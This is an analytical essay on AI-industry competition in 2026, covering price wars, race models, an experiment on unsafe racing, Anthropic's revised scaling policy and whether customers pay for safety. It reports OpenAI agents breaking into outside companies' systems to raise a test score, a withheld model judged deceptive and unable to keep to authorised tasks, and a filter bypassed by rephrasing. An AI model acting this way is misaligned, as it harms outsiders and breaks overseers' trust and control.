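The leading developers also use their own models to write code and run experiments, which could widen the capability gap much more than the lag in months. Epoch's average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index, or 2 points a month. Suppose AI assistance doubles the leaders' pace to 4 points a month while the followers stay at 2. After six months, the gap would have grown from 8 points to 20, but the lag would have grown only from four months to five, because the leaders would have gained those 20 points in five months. Followers can use AI assistance too, including the leaders' public models, so the gap widens only if the leaders' private models help research much more than the models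 available to followers.

Developers sometimes finish a model months before selling it, or never sell it. Raschka notes that they may have reached today's scores earlier with private models, which would make the technical gap larger than the published one. Withholding a model also prevents rivals from distilling it, but brings in no revenue from outside customers. A developer could therefore extend its technical lead while losing market share.

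### How the incumbents responded

In the summer of 2026, the leading AI developers competed for the low end of the market. Christensen's theory predicts the opposite, that incumbents will retreat from the low end as department stores did.

Liu reported in August that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Terra is a general-purpose model. Amazon, which resells both, describes Luna as suited to high-volume work such as summarising and classifying documents. OpenAI therefore made the larger cut on the model suited to the AI market's closest equivalent to rebar, the low-end product in the steel market.

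Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Sonnet 5's output from $10 to $15 per million tokens after 31 August, as shown in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the price list for Amazon's cloud service for AI models. Anthropic dropped the increase, and Sonnet 5.5 still costs $10. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI each sold a small model whose output cost less than that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Some customers, including Pylon, paid even less because vendors gave them free credits.

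Google competed on the cost of hard tasks. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon was about as good a coding agent as Fable 5.2, at about half the cost per task (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

The incumbents also had competitive cheap products before these cuts. In April, CAISI chose OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as an American model comparable to V4-Pro in ability and price. V4-Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it.

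Premise 4 is false as stated, because the incumbents responded within about six weeks of Kimi K3's release in July. Competition among them and falling running costs probably also influenced their timing.

The reason may be that selling a cheap model does not require a different kind of company. A department store that matched a discounter's prices would have earned a much lower return, because its stock sold more slowly. An AI developer uses the same researchers and chips to make its small and large models, and customers buy both through the same account. It can also distil its own large model to make the small one. Because it has already paid for the research, it gains from any sale priced above the cost of running the model.

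So far, most spending has gone to the incumbents. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories, according to Liu.

A quick response may not be profitable. After an 80% price cut, OpenAI needs to sell five times as many Luna tokens to collect the same revenue, and it has to pay to run the model for all of them. Kodak moved into digital cameras, but the move was not profitable enough to save the company.

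The one group of customers Anthropic does leave to its rivals is in China, where it offers no service. A video creator in Chengdu told Liu that Anthropic had repeatedly blocked his account, although he still considered Claude smarter at complex coding. Chinese developers therefore have a large home market where one of the strongest competitors has chosen not to operate.

### Whether cheap models take sales from expensive ones

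In Igami's study of disk drives, incumbents innovated more slowly than entrants mainly because new products would take sales from their existing ones. The AI developers' willingness to sell cheap models therefore needs explaining, since those models could take sales from their more expensive ones.

Here is a made-up example. A developer handles 100 tasks at $10 each, and a rival's $1 model can now do 60 of them. If the developer offers nothing cheaper, those 60 tasks leave and it earns 40 × $10 = $400. If it launches a $1 model as good as the rival's and keeps half of the 60, it earns $430. But suppose that its cheap model is better and can do 70 tasks. It still keeps half of the original 60, but ten tasks that would have paid $10 now pay $1, so it earns

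30 × $1 + 10 × $1 + 30 × $10 = $340.

Matching the rival costs this developer nothing, because those sales were already lost. Beating the rival costs it $90. A developer therefore has reason to keep its cheap model from becoming too useful. Anthropic's higher price for long requests to Haiku 5.5 might be a way of keeping Haiku out of long agent jobs that would otherwise go to Sonnet or Opus. (Long requests also take more computing.)

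Holding back a cheap product is profitable only while rivals' models can't do the ten extra tasks, and that period is short because open-weight models are a few months behind. The larger danger is losing sales to competitors, since on OpenRouter ageing frontier versions lost most of their revenue share to other developers' newer models. Igami's model implies that firms in this position should launch the cheap product themselves, and the AI developers have done so.

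### Who controls computing power, distribution and data

Azoulay and colleagues expect incumbents to win for a different reason. They draw on the economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that an innovator's profits depend on how easily others can copy the innovation and on who controls the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to turn it into a product. In one of their examples, patents on synthetic insulin expired over two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

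They list six such assets in AI: computing facilities for training, the capacity to run models for customers, safety and governance procedures, influence over benchmarks, large stocks of private data, and the data that a model's users generate. They argue that a few large companies will control these assets and confine newcomers to building applications on top of the leaders' models. One reason is the cost of training. Meta, for example, planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices.

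Open-weight hosting contradicts part of this argument. A small developer doesn't need its own data centres to reach customers if hosts will run its model. In December 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) announced models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team alongside ones from Google and OpenAI. Customers could switch to them without rewriting their applications. This gave Chinese entrants access to Amazon's customers and computing power, which the chapter expected incumbents to ration.

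This still fits Teece's theory, which predicts that the owner of the scarce asset will collect the profit. Amazon earns money from hosting whether its customers choose Claude or Kimi. The chapter treats large technology companies as one group of incumbents, but the companies that own the computers and those that build the best models have different interests. Control of computing power protects the companies that own the computers, but it protects a developer that rents them only if the owners want it to.

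The other assets favour incumbents more clearly. Entrants still have to obtain the computing power to train each new model. Developers that publish their weights also collect less user data, because when a customer runs Kimi on Amazon's servers, for example, Moonshot doesn't see the conversations.

Azoulay and colleagues allowed for one exception, a "rogue" technology giant that might publish its models to weaken its competitors. They had Meta in mind. Chinese companies, including the giant Alibaba, have since taken on that role, and Amazon joined them on 1 December by releasing Ergo.

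### How scrutiny of large developers can help newcomers

Azoulay and colleagues count safety procedures among the incumbents' advantages. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Safety vs. Performance*, using a mathematical model in which safety requirements make it easier for newcomers to enter.

The model has an incumbent and a newcomer, and customers choose whichever performs better. Each company decides what fraction of its training examples to label with the best-performing answer and what fraction with the safest one. The two kinds of answer differ, so training for safety reduces performance. Each company must keep its safety violations below a limit to avoid damaging its reputation. The crucial assumption is that the incumbent's limit is stricter, because regulators and the public watch large companies more closely.

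Suppose that the incumbent has unlimited data and the newcomer has no safety limit. The incumbent's model still has some error in performance, *G*, because it partly follows the safe answers. The newcomer trains only for performance, and its error falls as it gathers more data, *N*. Jagadeesan and colleagues use an exponent of 0.34, estimated from real language models. Ignoring constants, the newcomer draws level when

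1 / *N*^0.34 = *G*, or *N* = (1/*G*)^2.94.

*N* is finite whenever *G* is above zero, so a newcomer with limited data can match an incumbent with unlimited data.

If the incumbent's data are limited too, the newcomer's advantage depends on how much data the incumbent has. When the incumbent has little, the newcomer needs about as much. In a middle range, the newcomer's requirement grows with the 0.75th power of the incumbent's data, so if the incumbent collects ten times as much, the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much. Beyond that range, the newcomer's requirement stops growing, because the incumbent's error comes almost entirely from its safety training and extra data barely reduces it.

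The size of the advantage depends heavily on how much safety reduces performance. The formula gives an *N* of about 870 if *G* is 0.1 and about 760,000 if *G* is 0.01, so cutting the performance loss to a tenth multiplies the data a newcomer needs by about 870. A newcomer with its own safety limit needs even more data, and the amount grows steeply as its limit approaches the incumbent's. The measured performance losses from safety are mostly small, so the model predicts that they help newcomers little in ordinary work.

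Safeguards put American models at a larger disadvantage in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards they had switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks. A legitimate security researcher choosing between the public versions would therefore find a smaller American lead than in the tests, and for some tasks might get help only from Kimi K3.

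The assumption that entrants face less scrutiny than incumbents is partly right. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly no open ones. But Chinese entrants face other kinds of scrutiny. American security agencies have accused several of them of improper distillation, and AT&T won't use their models.

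Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that they model entry and not long-run survival. This matters because a newcomer that succeeds becomes large, attracts scrutiny and loses its advantage. The model also assumes that customers all want the same thing and that safety reduces performance, though some kinds of safety might not. It leaves out prices and computing power, although the entrants' main attraction is price and their main shortage is chips. Jagadeesan and colleagues still usefully warn that stricter scrutiny of dominant firms can increase competition by letting in newcomers that compete by being less safe.

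### Which incumbents a price war would hurt

Some incumbents can better afford to respond to cheaper entrants than others. Google can fund cheap models from its advertising revenue, and Amazon can draw on its retail and cloud businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling AI and on investors' willingness to keep funding them.

Suppose a price war halves what everyone earns from AI models. A developer that sells nothing else loses half its revenue. A conglomerate that gets 5% of its revenue from models loses only 2.5%, and if it also rents out computers, the extra usage may make up for some of that. The conglomerate could keep prices low for years, until the specialised developer had to cut its research or find a buyer.

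A price war could therefore harm careful developers even if the incumbents keep the whole market between them. Anthropic, which received the highest safety grade from the Future of Life Institute, is one of the most exposed. Google's grade was only slightly lower, so a shift of customers from Anthropic to Google would be a smaller loss for safety than a shift to xAI or DeepSeek, but it would still remove the developer with the best safety record.

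There is little sign of this yet. Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI made its deepest price cuts. But Cloutier and colleagues attribute much of Anthropic's rise to coding and agent work, and customers abandon ageing models fastest in programming. Anthropic has to keep producing better models to hold those customers, and it has no other large business to fund the research if margins fall.

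## Competition that makes careful developers less careful

In the fourth kind of displacement, a careful developer survives by giving up its safety work. This can happen even if buyers still want more capability and no rival is cheap. A rival only has to be close enough to overtake a developer that slows down.

The leading developers' closest rivals are usually each other. Most of this pressure would therefore remain if every cheap entrant left the market.

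### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) offers a simple model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

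A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for the leader and 0.6 for the rival, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The rival can win by setting its own safety just below 0.5, and it does so because winning gives it a payoff of about 0.5, while staying behind gives it 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

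Now suppose the leader chooses 0.6, for a score of 0.3. To win, the rival would have to cut its safety to just below 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3. Staying behind also gives it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by competing. So 0.6 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to compete, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ, the rival must lower its safety to *s* − Δ to win. It stays behind as long as

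*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead in the example shrank from 0.3 to 0.1, the same team would still win, but its safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would double to 80%.

Only the nearest rival affects the leader's caution in this calculation. A cheap entrant three months behind makes no difference if another frontier developer is one month behind. But having more teams tends to bring the nearest rival closer. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

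Knowing more about one another makes the teams less safe in that two-team case. If neither team knew any capabilities, including its own, the chance of disaster would be 50% instead of 67%. AI developers publish their test scores and sell their models, so they know roughly how their capabilities compare.

The pressure also depends on how much a team gains from carelessness. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, so that skill mattered more and skimping less, the 67% would fall to 42%. In practice, dropping some precautions would hardly help in a race. Anthropic's newer misuse filter, for example, adds about 1% to computing. But a six-week delay would matter more, since Raschka found that the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by 93 days, and six weeks is almost half of that. Competition should therefore lead developers to drop pauses and delays before they drop filters.

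The model has one race, one winner and no customers. Real developers release one AI system after another and can regain a lost lead, so they have less reason to gamble on any one release.

### What newer models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which developers choose their speed. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into more capable models. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer ruins them all.

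In Gan's main scenario, three competing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, so the scenario illustrates the incentives and does not estimate the real danger.

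Gan's main addition is to separate the reasons for racing. Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period, which gives a total of 1.39 for the racing developers. A developer in the race accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts that total by at least 0.083. Under the common rule a cut of 0.0025 is enough. Almost all of the difference comes from the prize:

| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Cut in total danger needed to outweigh it |
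|---|---|
| Later payoffs are worth less | 0.0025 |
| Most of the danger falls on the other developers | 0.005 |
| Rivals become likelier to win the prize | 0.075 |

This split depends heavily on the assumptions, because Gan chose how strongly the prize attracts developers so that they would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the required cut falls from 0.083 to 0.017.

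Gan also estimates what one developer could achieve alone in this model. If it slowed to the pace of the common rule while the others chose freely, they would slow down somewhat too, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. To achieve this, the developer would have to give up nearly all its capability research.

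More safety research doesn't stop the race in Gan's model either. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the developers also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. They take the extra computing power from serving customers, whose payments the model leaves out. Real developers need that revenue, so they couldn't shift computing power as freely.

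Racing isn't inevitable in every model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two firms that can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of progress in safety. When the danger is low, the firms may race for ever. At intermediate levels, racing and going slowly can both be stable, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patient firms favour going slowly. Gan's summary of the model adds that hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain, because neither firm can check that the other is keeping to it. Firms may therefore need information about each other's capabilities to end a race, even though such information makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

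### An experiment with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediate points, 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe.

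The game lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know when it would end. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split the points. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Choosing Unsafe once could raise a player's expected earnings considerably, even in the riskiest group. Two players who chose Safe for nine rounds would each earn 9 + 50 = 59 points. If one of them chose Unsafe once and the other didn't respond, the one who chose Unsafe would win outright with 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 points. The chance of a setback would be 90% / 9 = 10%, so that player's expected earnings would be about 99 points.

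Neither prediction that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance came true. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The finding about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis.

In that analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead was instead estimated to make another Unsafe choice more likely.

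The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player did next. For a player who was tied with the rival and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. If developers behave the same way, one careless company can make careful ones less careful whether or not it is winning.

The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is too strong. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people less careful. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI developer's mistakes can hurt people outside the race.

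### Promises that developers have weakened

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

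Anthropic's explanation closely resembles the race models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

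Anthropic wrote in the July version of the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the promise because of competition it expected, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that developers of AI that could automate AI research be able to protect their models from the strongest plausible attackers, including the most capable states. For itself, it promises ambitious research projects on security, reports on the risks of its models, some outside review, and a public "roadmap" of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments.

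Anthropic kept its promise to maintain misuse filters at least as robust as its first ones. This fits the prediction that competition weakens pauses before it weakens filters, although one company's policy is weak evidence for a general rule.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for giving up hard limits on releasing models, but credits it with honesty. Officially withdrawing a promise is better than quietly breaking it later, though it removes a test that outsiders could apply. They could have checked whether Anthropic paused when its policy required it to, but they can't easily check whether it has weighed benefits against risks correctly.

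The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that other developers have also made their promises depend on what rivals do. Such conditions can make a developer's requirements stricter or looser. Anthropic promises to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment.

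A clause like OpenAI's gives the least careful developer influence over the others. One reckless release could lead a company to loosen its rules even if it had no commercial need to respond. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They note that most such efforts remain voluntary, so a company can usually rewrite its own rules.

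### Calls for a slowdown, and actual delays

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). That month, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed. It describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone, and calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

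In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), are that AI is speeding up the development of its own successors and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

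Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to only one unilaterally. Anthropic would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, with access much like an employee's. The other two were limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's IPO filing. Anthropic will accept the evaluators but won't slow down on its own, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI.

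On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the first joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up safety controls, internal teams to check them, outside audits and oversight by board committees. As Gan points out, the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes.

Two developers nevertheless held back models on their own that autumn. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised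 to do.

This is good evidence that a safety test can still stop a release during a race. Withholding the model did OpenAI limited harm, however, because it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back the earlier model, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product.

Anthropic delayed its next model at an earlier stage. It put off pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than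 a few months apart.

The six-week delay probably slows dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Six weeks may still be useful for the delay's main purpose, which was to make one particular model safer and harder to steal.

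Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. This could have a larger effect because it would apply repeatedly. Lifland estimates that, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers can keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

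Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Others doubt that the training delay put Anthropic at any disadvantage. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway, which outsiders can't yet rule out.

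### Whether restraint only hands over the lead

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, a less careful one would take the lead. Fudan University summarises a mid-2026 report in which Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would achieve much less than a joint one, because that developer would fall behind without making the world much safer. Anthropic therefore proposed a pause only if the leading developers in several countries stopped together and could verify each other's pause.

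Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives illustrative numbers. He supposes that things go well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping while its rivals continued.

A short delay can still make sense with the same numbers. If a delay raised Anthropic's 80% to 85%, its advantage over the rival would grow from 20 points to 25. The delay would then be worthwhile as long as Anthropic kept more than four fifths (20/25) of its chance of ending up in the lead.

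Gan's main scenario gives a rough idea of how much a delay would reduce that chance. If a developer fell six weeks behind two equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 31%, which is well within the limit. Falling a year behind would halve its chance, to about 17%. Even if the extra year made its AI completely safe, that would barely make up for the lower chance of winning. Fear of handing over the lead is therefore a much better argument against a long pause than against a delay of a few weeks.

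But the argument depends on Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its rivals, and other developers may believe the same of themselves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the more developers dislike the prospect of a rival's success, the fewer precautions the leader takes. Distrust of a rival's precautions could have a similar effect, so a race among companies that each consider themselves the most responsible could be especially dangerous.

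*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the claim that a developer must stay in front to do useful safety research. Racing also leaves less time for that research. If it makes developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each model for safety work. A lead is useful for safety only if the developer eventually uses some of it to slow down.

Other critics object that a conditional promise can excuse any retreat. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that a pledge to slow down only if every other leading developer does so "never has to be kept", because one of them will always refuse. It notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it promised to pause and $380 billion when it withdrew the promise, but does not claim that the higher valuation caused the change. It accepts that Anthropic's reasoning about competition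 was sound; its concern is that this reasoning led the most safety-focused company to drop its own commitment to pause.

That objection is strongest when the condition is vague. A developer that says it will slow down if others do can always find someone who hasn't. It would have fewer excuses if it named the competitors that counted and the evidence it would accept, and let outsiders judge whether the condition had been met. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about earlier temporary slowdowns, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals helps, because verifying a joint slowdown requires some way of seeing inside the companies.

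Competition may also make developers more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy a careful company's practices. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of those practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few such messages those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and rivals are more likely to copy a practice that attracts staff and takes little effort than one that delays them by months.

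The record of 2026 doesn't fully support either side. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even though competition had not yet forced it to, which supports the critics. But it later delayed a model without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI withheld one that had failed its tests, so neither company treated competition as a reason to abandon all restraint. Those delays lasted weeks, however, while Amodei wants an extra year or two. No leading developer has yet shown that it would accept a delay that long on its own.

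## When customers pay for safety

If customers will pay more for a safer model, or choose it over an equally capable rival, competition rewards safety work and developers have less reason to cut it. Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety research and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability".

Safety spending gives a developer a lasting advantage only if four conditions hold:

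1. The buyer gains from it.
2. The buyer can see it, or can at least tell a safer model from a less safe one.
3. Rivals cannot cheaply copy it.
4. It does not cost the buyer more in lost capability than it returns.

A safeguard can meet three of these conditions and still earn its developer nothing. For example, buyers won't pay extra for protection they can't detect. If rivals can offer the same protection within weeks, buyers will soon stop paying extra for it.

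### Who gains from a safeguard

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that the agent makes a mistake that does $1 million of damage. A safeguard costing $1,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. On average it would save

(0.5% − 0.2%) × $1,000,000 = $3,000 a year,

which is three times its cost. A company that would bear the whole loss itself should buy the safeguard.

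But suppose the company would bear only 20% of the loss, because its suppliers would absorb the rest or because it has only $200,000 to lose before going bankrupt. Its gain is then 20% × $3,000 = $600, so it declines. It pays only if its share of the loss is above one third ($1,000 / $3,000). Economists call harm to anyone other than the buyer or seller an externality. How much of the harm reaches the buyer depends largely on contracts, insurance and liability law.

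Making a safeguard cheaper attracts buyers who bear less of the loss. Anthropic cut the extra computing its misuse filter needs from 23.7% to about 1%. The same proportional cut would lower the price of the $1,000 safeguard to about $42, and a buyer who bore as little as 1.4% of the loss would then pay for it. A careful developer may therefore gain more customers by making its safeguards cheaper than by making them stronger.

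Extra safety can also cost buyers more than it saves them. Suppose a second safeguard, again costing $1,000, would cut the chance of a mistake from 0.2% to 0.15%. It would save only $500, so even a company that bore the whole loss would be right to refuse it. A rival could leave it out, charge less and win that customer, just as a maker of simpler disk drives could win customers who didn't need more storage.

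The company that bears 20% of the loss reaches that point much sooner. With no safeguard, its expected loss is 0.5% × $1,000,000 × 20% = $1,000 a year, so even a perfect safeguard would be worth only $1,000 a year to it. A market can therefore provide more safety than its customers demand and still provide too little for everyone else.

Customers' demand for safety should rise, however, as they give agents more valuable work, just as their demand for capability has. If the company let the agent handle payments ten times as large, a mistake could do $10 million of damage. At a 20% share, the first safeguard would then save the company $6,000, so the company would buy it. A company protected by bankruptcy would still decline, because it couldn't lose more than $200,000.

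### Three kinds of safety

The four conditions give very different answers for three things that a careful developer might spend money on.

| | Buyer gains? | Buyer can see it? | Hard for rivals to copy? | Worth the lost capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that stays within its instructions | Yes | Only with heavy use or good tests | For a while | Yes |
| A filter against weapons misuse | Hardly | Mostly when it blocks legitimate work | No | For most buyers it costs almost nothing; for some biologists, no |
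| A delayed release | Only if the delay fixes faults that affect buyers | They see the delay but not what it prevented | No | Rarely |

An agent that stays within its instructions doesn't delete files without being asked or obey a hostile command hidden in an email. This benefits the buyer, who usually owns the files and passwords at risk. Keeping an agent within its instructions reduces its capability only slightly, since an agent that does what its user asked is also a better agent. When an agent exceeds its instructions, some of the harm can also fall on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems.

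This kind of safety is hard to see because serious mistakes are rare. Suppose one model makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, a safer one in one out of 10,000, and a company tries each on 500 tasks. The worse model has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finishing the trial without a serious mistake, and the safer model about a 95% chance. Most such trials would therefore show no difference, even though one model makes serious mistakes ten times as often. A bank that runs a million tasks a month would soon notice the difference, but a small company might learn of it only from its first accident.

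Copying is also a problem for a developer whose selling point is safety. Researchers publish many of their safety methods, and Amodei wants rivals to copy Anthropic's practices. Each practice rivals copy makes the industry safer but gives customers one less reason to prefer Claude. A developer therefore has to keep renewing a lead in reliability, just as it does a lead in capability.

Filters against weapons misuse do worse on almost every condition. A law firm gains no more from a filter against biological weapons than the rest of the public does. The firm never notices a filter that works, though a drug company may. A company that runs a public chatbot is a partial exception, because it would be somewhat embarrassed if a user misused the chatbot. Anthropic has published how its filters work, and they need little extra computing, so a rival could copy them cheaply but has little commercial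 reason to.

The pressure to filter well comes mainly from governments. After Anthropic released Fable, Amazon researchers reportedly got it to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. They told the White House, and an export control on the model followed, according to media reports described by Fortune (2026). Amazon's motives may have been mixed, since it owns part of Anthropic and also sells competing models. Still, the government penalized a weak safeguard that customers had not asked Anthropic to strengthen.

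A delayed release is the most expensive of the three for the developer. On OpenRouter, the median frontier version loses half its share of revenue in about twelve weeks. If rivals keep to their own schedules, a developer that releases a model six weeks late loses roughly

1 − 0.5^(6/12) ≈ 29%

of the revenue the model would have earned in its lifetime. In programming, where the share halves in nine weeks, the figure is about 37%. The true loss is smaller, because the developer's previous model keeps selling in the meantime.

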